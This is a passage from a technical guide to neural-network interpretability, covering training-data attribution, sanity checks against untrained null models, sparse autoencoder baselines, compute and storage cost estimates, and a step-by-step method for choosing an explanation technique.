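The most influential images for the later layers sometimes came from many unrelated classes. Pfahler and Morik traced these to large updates made when the network was still nearly untrained. In a second network, which classified graphs of interacting proteins, all but the last two layers responded almost equally to every class. Pfahler and Morik suspected that this network had more layers than it needed, and a version with a single graph layer was about as accurate (71%, against 71.5%). The method needed 1.5 to 1.9 terabytes of storage for these two fairly small networks.

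Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, divide up the network's output itself, and do so exactly. For each training step from θₛ to θₛ₊₁,

change in output = (average of ∇f on the straight line from θₛ to θₛ₊₁) · (θₛ₊₁ − θₛ)

This is integrated gradients applied to weights instead of pixels. For example, if f = θ² and a step moves θ from 1 to 3, the gradient at the start is 2, which gives a predicted change in f of 2 × 2 = 4. The average gradient between those points is 4, which gives the true change of 4 × 2 = 8.

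The change in the weights is a sum of contributions from training examples and weight decay, so ExPLAIND produces a score for every combination of weight, example and step, plus separate scores for weight decay. These scores and the network's initial output add up to its final output. A developer can sum the scores over a layer, a class of examples or a stage of training. When the average was computed at 100 points per step, the scores reproduced every decision of three small networks. With 10 points, they reproduced only 75% of the decisions of one of the networks, a transformer.

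That transformer learned modular addition, the task Nanda and colleagues used to study grokking. It had nearly memorised the training pairs by step 800 and reached 100% test accuracy at step 1,939. The output layer had the most influence during memorisation, and then the influence of the attention layer and the first feed-forward layer peaked. In the last phase, weight decay had more influence than the examples, and the input embeddings were the only part whose influence kept growing. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the middle layers first learned a general way to represent the numbers, and the outer layers then adapted to it. Their account adds detail to the phase Nanda and colleagues called cleanup.

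To test this, they copied the attention layer and the first feed-forward layer from the finished network into a new one with otherwise random weights. The new network generalised within 200 steps, without memorising first. Copying the attention layer alone had the same effect. Swapping the finished outer layers into earlier checkpoints also improved their predictions, while other combinations made them worse. These interventions are stronger evidence for the account than the scores, though they come from one small task.

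Eichin and colleagues also applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of the early improvement, and attention layers gained influence after about step 60,000. The researchers had only 37 checkpoints and no access to the original batches, so they simulated one update at each checkpoint on similar text. The results describe those simulated updates, not all the training between checkpoints.

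Dividing a model's output exactly among its training examples does not predict how the output would change if the model were retrained without some of them. On an image classifier trained on two CIFAR classes, ExPLAIND's example scores had an LDS of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for both TracIn and single-model TRAK. Eichin and colleagues state that their scores describe one training run and are not causal. For example, two near-identical photographs can both receive credit, though removing either might change little.

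### Which region of which training image

Even a correct score for a photograph doesn't show whether the animal or the caption was responsible. *Training feature attribution* combines both kinds of attribution. Bacha and George first score a training image by the cosine between its gradient and the test image's gradient:

s = cos(∇L(test), ∇L(m))

They then take the derivative of s with respect to each pixel of the training image and smooth the result with SmoothGrad. This produces a heatmap over the training image that depends on the test image. For a training image showing a person and a dog, the heatmap highlighted the person when the test image was labelled "person" and the dog when it was labelled "dog".

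To check the heatmaps, Bacha and George kept only the highest-scoring pixels of a training image, replaced the rest with an average colour and trained a small network on the result for one more step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.08 on average when they kept the top 20% of pixels, but rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20%. The advantage was no longer statistically clear when they kept 70%. One extra step is a much weaker test than retraining because it leaves out everything the network learned earlier.

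The method can help explain an error. In one case, a network labelled a sheep "dog". Of the two training images that counted most strongly against the right answer, one showed a Dalmatian and the other showed a dog with a sheep. The heatmap for the second image highlighted the dog.

Tracing a behaviour back to training examples can also reveal a shortcut that is absent from the test image. Bacha and George trained a classifier on sheep and cows after adding a red square to the corner of the sheep pictures. The classifier then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in such a test image because there was no square to highlight. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and their heatmaps highlighted the square. In another experiment, they varied the share of dog pictures in a training set that had a patch, from 0% to 100%. As the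 share rose, the network mistook more patched ships for dogs, and more of the highest-scoring pixels in the training images fell inside the patch.

In both experiments, the researchers had planted the patch and knew where to look. The fox developer could apply the method to an uncaptioned fox that the network labels "badger". If the heatmaps highlight the captions of influential training photographs, the developer can test the captions' effect in only a few training runs by painting them out, as in the forked runs. Removing the 2,000 captioned photographs instead would also remove 40% of the foxes, so a change in the output could come from having fewer foxes.

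## Comparing an explanation with one from an untrained network

Explanation methods return a result for any network, even an untrained one with random weights. Suppose a probe reads the caption from a middle layer of the fox classifier with 95% accuracy. Before concluding that the network learned to encode captions, the developer should train the same probe on an untrained copy. Random layers preserve much of the information in a photograph, so the probe might reach 90% there too, in which case only the other five percentage points could be a result of training.

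A *null model* is a system that cannot contain the mechanism under study. If an analysis gives much the same explanation for the null model as for the trained network, that explanation is not evidence of the mechanism. A bank that only wants to know what someone could recover from its stored activations doesn't need this comparison.

### Heatmaps from random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied the control to attribution methods. They took a trained image classifier and re-initialised its output layer, then the layer below, and so on until the whole network was random. At each stage, they compared the heatmap for a photograph with the trained network's heatmap for the same photograph. In another test, they trained small networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. A heatmap that reflects what a network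 has learned should change in both tests.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test. *Guided backpropagation*, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps hardly changed when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. A viewer can easily mistake the outline of a fox in such a heatmap for evidence that the network used the fox to make its prediction.

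With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, because both methods multiply gradients by the pixel values. The ranking of scores by absolute value also stayed similar, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, had already objected to an earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). About 80% of the pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit are black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients scores them zero in every network. These shared zeros alone push the rank correlation close to 1. Without them, it fell to about 0.4, the same as for one image multiplied separately by two random vectors. It fell to zero when the scores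 kept their signs. Integrated gradients therefore depends on the weights, but a heatmap that shows only the size of each score can hide this.

The result of this comparison also depends on the task. If a picture contains only a digit, the explanations for a random network and a trained one may both highlight it, so their similarity is weak evidence about the method. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) put two objects in each picture and let only one determine the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted both objects for a random network but only the relevant one for the trained network, so it passed the check. The evidence consists of example images, which show that the method can respond to training but not how reliably it does.

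Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. First, pure noise gets an excellent score because two noisy heatmaps never resemble each other, which favours the plain gradient, since it is noisy in ReLU networks. Second, re-initialising from the top leaves the lower layers intact, and their strongest activations tend to keep dominating. For example, if one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger effect at most about 6% of the time. A faithful heatmap should therefore stay partly the same. In occlusion tests, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did better than the plain gradient, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation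 only as a yes-or-no test, so a developer can reject a method whose heatmaps never change but should not prefer the one whose heatmaps change most.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages the heatmaps of about 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. The other drops the comparison of two heatmaps and measures how much more disordered the scores become:

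relative rise = (entropy for the random network − entropy for the trained network) / entropy for the trained network

If the entropy of the scores rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the result is 0.25. None of the ten attribution methods tested this way was consistently the best across four combinations of network and dataset.

### A random BERT and 300 film reviews

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

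*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network and averaged the token vectors in each layer. They correlated each layer's principal components with whether the review was positive or negative. Some of the correlations had a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

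The researchers deliberately left out any correction for multiple comparisons. Suppose an analyst tests 500 components that have nothing to do with sentiment. At a threshold of 0.05, about 25 will look significant, and with 300 sentences a correlation of 0.12 is enough. Two corrections are common:

- *Bonferroni* divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it becomes 0.0001, which takes a correlation of about 0.22.
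- *Benjamini–Hochberg* is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 · k / m, and accepts everything up to that point. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the accepted findings are false on average.

The researchers do not expect the correlations in the random BERT to survive such a correction. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss because it may not be due to chance. A random BERT still gives different words different vectors, so the average vector can reveal whether a review contains "awful". The 2018 workshop paper mentions a similar result for images, in which Alain and Bengio used features from an untrained convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits with an error of 2%.

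### Measuring the difference that training makes

The remedy proposed in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to compare the trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. The analyst runs the complete analysis on B null models and computes

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With B random networks, the smallest possible p is 1 / (B + 1), so an analyst needs at least 20 to get below 0.05. An analyst who tests 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs at least 239 to reach the corrected threshold of 0.05/12.

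The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks:

| Task | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (BERT) | Every layer does much better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Layers do better | Only the middle layers do better, and by much less |
| Latitude and longitude of places (Pythia-160M) | About 100 standard deviations better, even before the first block | About 25 standard deviations better in the last layers |

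Much of the information about parts of speech is already in BERT's embeddings, the vectors that represent single tokens before the first block, and it is still present after layers with random weights. The results for parts of speech therefore do not mean that BERT's other layers lack this information. Comparison with an untrained network measures what the trained layers add, whereas selectivity concerns what the probe could memorise.

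For the place names, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks after them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random blocks lowered this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones. This small gain can amount to 25 standard deviations if the random networks hardly differ from each other, so that figure shows how reliable the gain is, not how large.

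### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in new text activate that feature. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and random networks. When the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. The descriptions therefore seem to depend on regularities in the text, which random layers pass on.

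The features themselves did differ. In random networks, most features responded to one or a few specific tokens in every layer, while in trained networks, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. A feature that responds only to "fox" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. Anyone who claims that an SAE has found abstract features should report a measure like this as well as the usual scores.

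Trained and random networks do not always score similarly. Among the smallest Pythia models, random networks scored lower than trained ones, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of score distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. SAEs also recovered much more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Chess may differ from language because rare words already carry meaning in a text, whereas concepts such as a knight fork are not explicit in the moves.

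In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language models trained and randomised part of the SAE. They froze either the encoder or the decoder's directions at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts in the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. But every baseline still learned something. In the limited version, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a lot in a layer of 2,304 units, where two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. That version's good scores are therefore weak evidence that the directions in an ordinary SAE are arbitrary.

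An experiment on artificial data supports the paper's conclusion better. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them frequent ones. The Top-k SAE recovered 43%.

Methods based on interventions have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Méloux and colleagues, who searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even in random networks. It also cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues about *causal abstraction*, which matches the steps of a proposed algorithm to parts of a network and tests the match by swapping activations. Existing methods of this kind can also find an algorithm in random networks. As the permitted match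 becomes more flexible, more of the algorithm can come from the match rather than the network.

### Four kinds of error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler model that should answer questions about the network. The researcher has to state which questions q matter, which explanations e are allowed, and how to measure the error D of an answer. The best explanation has the lowest average error:

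L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer from e)

For a probe, the question is which label goes with an activation vector, the allowed explanations are linear classifiers, and the error is the classification loss. An explanation can then go wrong in four ways:

- *Estimation error*: the result depends on chance, for example on the seed or on uncorrected tests. The correlations in the random BERT are a case of this.
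- *Misspecification*: even the best allowed explanation fits badly. If a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two input features is present and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common, the best weighted sum predicts 0.5 every time.
- *Non-identifiability*: incompatible explanations fit equally well, as when either of two redundant units is enough for the output.
- *Mismatch between measure and claim*: somebody reports a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes a property.

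Ordinary statistics deals with estimation error, and null models expose many mismatches, but neither resolves non-identifiability, which the researchers consider the deepest of the four problems. A trained network with two redundant units can outperform every random network and still leave two circuits that explain it equally well. Asking fewer questions cannot help choose between them, because any explanation that answers the full set correctly also answers any smaller set drawn from it.

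The paper also replies to several other views. In response to the view that better methods will fix these failures, it notes that many of the improvements so far, such as restricted probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical controls. Realists, who believe that a network implements one particular algorithm, still need evidence that singles it out. Preferring simple explanations does not help when two circuits are equally simple. Using purely descriptive statistics avoids questions of cause, but cannot test a claim that a certain unit carries out a certain step.

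The last view is that an explanation only has to be useful. The paper argues that a test of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no null model. This argument is less convincing when the user checks the result directly. If a heatmap leads the developer to the caption, and painting the caption out changes the label, it hardly matters what a random network's heatmap looks like. The paper also exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses.

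### Choosing a null model

Each null model removes something different, so the choice depends on which other explanation the analyst wants to rule out:

| Null model | What a clearly better result rules out |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The inputs and the network's design are enough to produce the result |
| Random weights, trained embeddings kept | The result comes from the embeddings alone |
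| One re-initialised block | The result does not depend on what that block learned |
| Randomly rotated activations | Arbitrary directions do as well as the layer's own units |
| Shuffled labels for the probe | The probe fits chance patterns |
| A network trained on shuffled labels | Training on these inputs gives the result, whatever the labels |
| A partly trained checkpoint | The result was already there at that step |

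Re-initialising one block gives later layers inputs unlike any from training, so a worse result does not show that the mechanism was in that block. Rotating the activations is useful for testing claims about single units, but not for testing ordinary linear probes, because their weights can be rotated to match. Shuffling a probe's labels does not change the network, so it cannot show what training contributed.

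A fully random network shows only the starting point of learning. Suppose a probe reads the caption with 90% accuracy at step 0, 97% at step 1,000 and 98% at the end. Training added eight points in total, but only one of them came after step 1,000, and that gain may be less than the difference between two seeds. Testing whether something developed during a certain period therefore requires the checkpoint from the start of that period as the null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends partly trained checkpoints but does not try them in its experiments.

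A curve can also change because the weights have grown. Heap and colleagues compared Pythia's weights at step 0 with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. On several SAE measures, the matched networks resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 network did. The developer could make a matched random copy of every checkpoint and plot the same measure for the copies. If their curve has the same shape, the scale of the weights is enough to explain that shape.

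To show that a change comes from the shortcut, the developer needs a second training run, with the same seed and number of steps, in which the caption is equally common on foxes and badgers. If the probe's accuracy rises in the same way in that run, the rise is not evidence that the network is learning the shortcut. For training-data attribution, the developer can rank the training photographs by how similar their gradients at step 0 are to the test photograph's gradient. Photographs that already rank highly at that step may simply look like the test photograph.

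## Estimating the cost before starting

Most of the computation in all three families is running the network, so a developer can compare methods by counting forward passes. A backward pass counts as about two forward passes, because each layer multiplies its incoming activations by its weights once in the forward pass but needs two multiplications of that size in the backward pass. One computes the gradient of the activations and the other computes the gradient of the weights.

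### Explaining one prediction

| Method | Passes | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | 1 forward | 1 |
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM, LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 |
| SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies | 50 forward, 50 backward | 150 |
| Integrated gradients with 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 150 |
| Occlusion of 196 patches | 197 forward | 197 |
| LIME or KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples | 2,000 forward | 2,000 |
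| Exact Shapley values for 20 input features | 2²⁰ forward | about 1,000,000 |
| Activation patching | 1 forward per component, after 2 initial runs | about 1 per component |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 4 for all components |

These figures assume inputs of equal length and one output to explain. They are slightly high for the gradient methods, because scoring input features does not require the gradients of the weights. Skipping those gradients lowers the figure to about 2 for the plain gradient and about 100 for integrated gradients.

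The figure for KernelSHAP assumes a single baseline, so each sampled subset takes one forward pass. Averaging over 100 background photographs raises the figure to 200,000 forward passes. Sarpong and Commey list the cost as the number of samples times the number of input features, which would apply if the developer chose the number of samples per feature.

Fifty steps may be too few for integrated gradients. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) mentions a budget of 200 steps for ordinary path methods, or 600 forward passes. An adaptive method in the same comparison took 2,040 steps on average, or about 6,120 forward passes. A developer can start with 50 steps and add more if the scores do not sum to the change in output.

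If the fox classifier processes 1,000 photographs a second, integrated gradients takes 0.15 seconds for one photograph and five minutes for all 2,000 captioned fox photographs. KernelSHAP takes two seconds for one and 67 minutes for all 2,000. For language models, the amount of computation also depends on how many outputs the developer explains. Explaining 200 generated tokens separately with integrated gradients takes 30,000 passes, while explaining the answer as a whole takes 150.

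Gradient methods also need more memory, because the software must keep activations until the backward pass uses them. *DAVE* (2026) puts their memory use at roughly √L times that of one forward pass, where L is the number of layers. Software can achieve this by storing only some activations and recomputing the rest, which adds about one forward pass per gradient.

### Patching many components

Activation patching takes about n × k forward passes for n input pairs and k components. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), the compute needed for attribution patching grows only with n.

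*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, reruns the model once for each attention step and each feed-forward step. For a transformer with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, that is 64 runs per pair, while patching every head separately takes 1,024. For 100 pairs, the totals are 6,400 and 102,400 forward passes, compared with 400 for attribution patching. Testing each token position separately multiplies the first two totals by the number of positions.

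Running attribution patching first and then exact patching on the 20 highest-scoring components takes 24 passes per pair. Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's test error on GPT-2, so measuring a few components exactly can remove much of the error if they are the ones that contribute most to it.

Other corrections also take less compute if the developer applies them selectively. Zhang and Wang applied their second-order term only to components that looked unreliable, between 7% and 19% of the total in three models, and still reduced the median error by 10% to 30%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses another variant, which averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. With five points, it takes about 17 forward passes per pair of inputs to cover all components.

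### Storing activations

Recording activations takes little computation but can fill a disk:

storage = tokens × width × bytes per number × layers

The width is the number of activations per token in one layer. The Kempner Institute gives the example of 16 sequences of 4,096 tokens, a width of 4,096 and 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each. Storing these activations takes 16 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 4 bytes, or about 1 GB per layer. By the same calculation, 2,048 such sequences take 137 GB per layer and 4.4 TB for 32 layers.

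Keeping only the last token of each sequence reduces the 137 GB to 34 MB. Using 16-bit numbers halves any of these figures, but the common NumPy file format does not support one of the usual 16-bit types, so the developer may need another format. The Kempner Institute advises allowing about 1.5 times the normal running time because the software must copy the activations off the GPU.

Sparse autoencoders need far more data than probes. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. The activations took up about 33 TB after compression. Each eight-GPU node processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten nodes finished in about six hours, using roughly 480 GPU-hours. A simpler set-up on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. To reach this speed, the engineers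 had to modify software built for serving models to users. Because that software merges and splits texts as it runs, they also had to record which token each activation came from.

Running a moderately sized model usually takes more compute than training the SAE. An SAE with 32,768 features on a layer of width 4,096 has about 0.27 billion weights. Training it on one token takes as much compute as three forward passes through the SAE, or about a tenth of a forward pass through a 7-billion-parameter model. With a million features, the SAE has 8.6 billion weights, and training it takes more compute than running the model.

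When training several sparse autoencoders (SAEs), it makes sense to record activations once and reuse them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Gemma Scope* that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them. They trained over 400 SAEs on the Gemma 2 models, using more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Storing 8 billion tokens' activations from a single site in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took about 100 TiB. Generating activations during SAE training may be better for a developer who already knows which settings to use or has little disk space.

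The successor project, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. Few organisations could repeat this work, but anyone can download the results.

### Multiplying by checkpoints and seeds

For training-dynamics analysis, every figure so far has to be multiplied:

total cost = cost at one checkpoint × number of checkpoints × number of seeds

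An integrated gradients analysis that takes 150 passes on one model takes 30,000 on 20 checkpoints from each of ten seeds. Storage grows in the same way. The PolyPythias runs and the five original runs contain 7,700 checkpoints, so van der Wal and colleagues evaluated only 27 of the 154 in each run, which cut the work by 82%. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads learn to handle ambiguous words, used all 154 checkpoints of a 14-million-parameter model but only 20 of a 410-million-parameter one. Starting with about 20 checkpoints and adding more wherever the results change usually takes less computation than analysing them all.

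A crosscoder grows with the number of checkpoints because each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder. He and colleagues fitted one to the output matrix of OLMo-2-7B at 32 checkpoints, and it has 8.6 billion parameters, more than the model. Fitting it took 16 to 32 GPU-hours, not counting the time to extract the matrices. Fitting a crosscoder to a layer's activations also requires running text through every checkpoint. Storing the activations for 100 million tokens at 32 checkpoints would take 26 TB, assuming a width of 4,096 and 16-bit numbers.

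Analysing a checkpoint that was never saved requires repeating part of the training. Suppose a GPU can run 10,000 tokens a second through a 7-billion-parameter model in a forward pass. Training takes as much compute as three forward passes per token, so repeating 20 billion tokens takes 6 million seconds, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. The model's weights take up only about 15 GB in 16-bit numbers, so saving too many checkpoints is a much smaller mistake than saving too few.

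To resume training, however, the developer needs more than the weights. Common training algorithms also keep running averages for each weight, which brings a full training state to about 90 GB here. To continue with the same examples, the developer also needs the data order. Even then, small differences in hardware or software can lead to a slightly different network.

### Tracing training examples

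Suppose the developer trained the fox classifier for 50 epochs. One forward and backward pass for each of the 10,000 photographs costs 30,000 forward passes, so the training run cost 1.5 million. The table assumes 1,000 forward passes a second:

| Method | Forward passes for the first test photograph | Time | Each further test photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, one seed | 15 billion | 174 days | 10,001 |
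| TracIn, three checkpoints | 90,000 | 90 seconds | 9 with stored gradients, otherwise about 90,000 |
| Influence functions | 90,000 | 90 seconds | 3 with stored gradients, otherwise about 30,000 |

The cost figure for influence functions covers two passes through the training set to estimate the curvature with EK-FAC and one for the gradients, but not the matrix calculations. With only three checkpoints, TracIn may be less accurate, as Barez and colleagues warn.

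Checking the scores takes much longer than computing them. A test with 32 random halves of the training set and two seeds for each half requires 64 shorter training runs, or 48 million forward passes. This takes about 13 hours, more than 500 times as long as computing the scores with either method.

Storing gradients saves time when the developer has many test photographs. If the fox classifier has 25 million weights, the gradient for one photograph takes 100 MB in 32-bit numbers, and the gradients for all 10,000 training photographs take 1 TB per checkpoint. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) keeps only the final layer's gradients, at three checkpoints. With 512 inputs and two outputs, that layer has 1,024 weights, so gradients for the whole training set would take about 41 MB per checkpoint. Computing them takes little more than a forward pass. But the scores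 then leave out any effect a photograph had on earlier layers, where the network may have learned to detect the caption.

*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) limits the work to a group of training examples that the developer has to select. The method simulates a few training updates for each one in advance, then runs two forward passes for each pair of training and test examples. With 1,000 training photographs, ten updates each and 100 test photographs, the simulation takes as much compute as about 30,000 forward passes, and the comparisons take 200,000 forward passes.

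Language models have much larger gradients. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) compresses them by keeping only the directions that matter most for influence scores and storing one bit for each. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this reduces the gradient of one example from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB. Processing an example took 0.247 seconds on one Nvidia B200 GPU. The method also needs a matrix of about 1 GB for each of the model's 448 linear layers. These matrices take up more space than the compressed gradients until the developer has stored gradients for about four million examples.

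On GPT-2, compressed gradients predicted the results of retraining almost as well as uncompressed K-FAC influence scores, and used 384 KB per example instead of 162 MB. Retraining the larger models would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues could only check whether compression preserved the EK-FAC rankings for those models.

Language models see most of their training data only once, so computing a gradient for every example takes about as much compute as the original training run. TracIn with three checkpoints takes three times as much. Developers therefore usually have to restrict attribution to the fine-tuning data or to a preselected part of the other training data.

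### Access, working time and published work

Some methods are impossible at any price without the right access:

| What the developer can get | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Outputs through a web interface | Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP |
| Final weights | Gradient methods, LRP, activation snapshots, patching |
| Final weights and training data | Influence functions |
| Weights of saved checkpoints | Measures, probes and attributions over time; TracIn if the training data are available too |
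| Full training states, data order and code | Forked runs, recreating missing checkpoints |

Even the first row requires an interface that returns scores or probabilities. It can also be expensive, because KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples of a 500-token prompt sends a million tokens to explain one answer.

Most models are released without their earlier checkpoints or versions trained from other random seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) discusses the objection that this makes it too hard to find out whether results generalise. It replies that the difficulty does not make the question less important, and that public collections such as Pythia and OLMo 2 already allow some of this work.

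These checkpoint collections differ in ways that can rule out a project. When He and colleagues looked for checkpoints from around step 1,000, they found that Olmo 3 had none between steps 0 and 1,000 of its first stage. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint was at step 5,000, and SmolLM3 had one only every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens. Pythia covers early training well, but the versions with ten seeds stop at 410 million parameters because van der Wal and colleagues lacked the computing power to train larger ones. *SwaFlow* (2026) provides 386 full training states and the data order for a different type of language model, so anyone can resume training from them.

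Published dictionaries save even more. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so a researcher who can choose which model to study may avoid training a dictionary. This does not help someone who has to explain their own network.

The work people do by hand can take longer than the computing. Reading the top examples for 32,768 features at two minutes each would take one person nearly 1,100 hours, so researchers have language models write most of the labels and then check a sample themselves. Checking 200 labels at the same rate would take under seven hours.

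### A budget for OLMo-2-7B

OLMo-2-7B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and public checkpoints. Suppose a developer wants to study one of its behaviours in 16-bit precision, using 200 prompts of 500 tokens each (100,000 tokens in total). On a GPU that processes an assumed 10,000 tokens a second, one forward pass over all the prompts takes ten seconds. The developer should measure the actual speed before relying on this estimate.

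| Task | Calculation | Cost on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature attribution** | | |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 150 × 10 s | 25 minutes |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 2,000 × 10 s | 5.6 hours |
| **Activation snapshots** | | |
| Record three layers | 1.5 × 10 s | 15 seconds, 2.5 GB |
| Attribution patching, then 20 exact patches | 24 × 10 s | 4 minutes |
| Record one layer for an SAE, 50 million tokens | 50 million / 10,000 s | 1.4 hours, 410 GB |
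| **Training-dynamics analysis** | | |
| Record three layers at 20 checkpoints | 20 × 15 s | 5 minutes, 49 GB |
| Integrated gradients at 20 checkpoints | 20 × 25 min | 8.3 hours |
| Compressed gradients for a million fine-tuning examples | 1 million × 0.247 s | at most 69 hours, about 300 GB |
| Train again with another seed, 4 trillion tokens | 3 × 4 trillion / 10,000 s | 333,000 hours |

Fifty million tokens is a modest amount for an SAE. Goodfire considers tens of millions enough for smaller models, but Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion. At 8 billion tokens, recording one layer would take more than nine days and 66 TB of storage. The 69 hours for computing the gradients is an upper estimate because it uses the time Heo and colleagues measured for the 32-billion-parameter model, though they measured it on a B200 GPU. The 300 GB includes the shared matrices.

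Downloading 20 checkpoints (about 290 GB) takes 49 minutes at 100 MB a second, roughly ten times as long as recording the activations. Writing a matched version of each of the 200 prompts for patching takes ten hours at three minutes each.

All the work in the table except the last row would take about three and a half days on one GPU. The last row would take two weeks on 1,000 GPUs. If the developer needs several seeds, the practical choice is to study the behaviour in the small Pythia models, provided they show it.

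## Choosing a method for the question at hand

A developer can choose a method in five steps:

1. State the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false. "The network pays attention to the caption" is too vague to test, but "painting out the caption lowers the 'fox' score" is not.
2. Name what the claim is about: one output, a layer or the course of learning. This selects the family of methods.
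3. Check access to the weights, the training data and saved checkpoints, since a missing one rules out some methods.
4. Take the cheapest method whose result could refute the claim. A heatmap cannot refute the claim about painting out the caption, because an output can depend on an input feature with a score of zero. Running the network with and without the caption can, and it takes two forward passes.
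5. Add one intervention and one null. The intervention changes the thing that the claim names. The null repeats the analysis where the claimed effect should be absent, for instance on an untrained network.

If the method chosen in step 4 is itself an intervention, only the null still needs to be added. A claim that a layer merely encodes something needs no intervention, because it isn't about whether the network uses that information. Someone who has no claim yet can look through heatmaps, neurons or SAE features for one to test, then begin at step 1.

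| Question | First method | Required check | Strongest claim allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this part of the input affect this output? | Run the network without it | Remove an equally large part elsewhere | Removing it in this way changes this output by this much |
| Which parts might matter? | Feature attribution with a stated baseline | Remove the top region; repeat the heatmap with random weights | This region affects this output |
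| Does this layer encode the property? | Linear probe with a control task | New data; an untrained copy if the claim is about learning | A linear probe can read it here, on inputs like these |
| Does the network use it there? | Activation patching in both directions | Patch from an input without the property | These activations carry part of the property's effect |
| What else does the layer represent? | Neurons, or an SAE | Change the feature; retrain the SAE with another seed | The layer has a feature that responds to this and affects the output |
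| When did the behaviour appear? | Measure it at about 20 checkpoints | A control run without the suspected cause; several seeds | In these runs, it appeared between these checkpoints |
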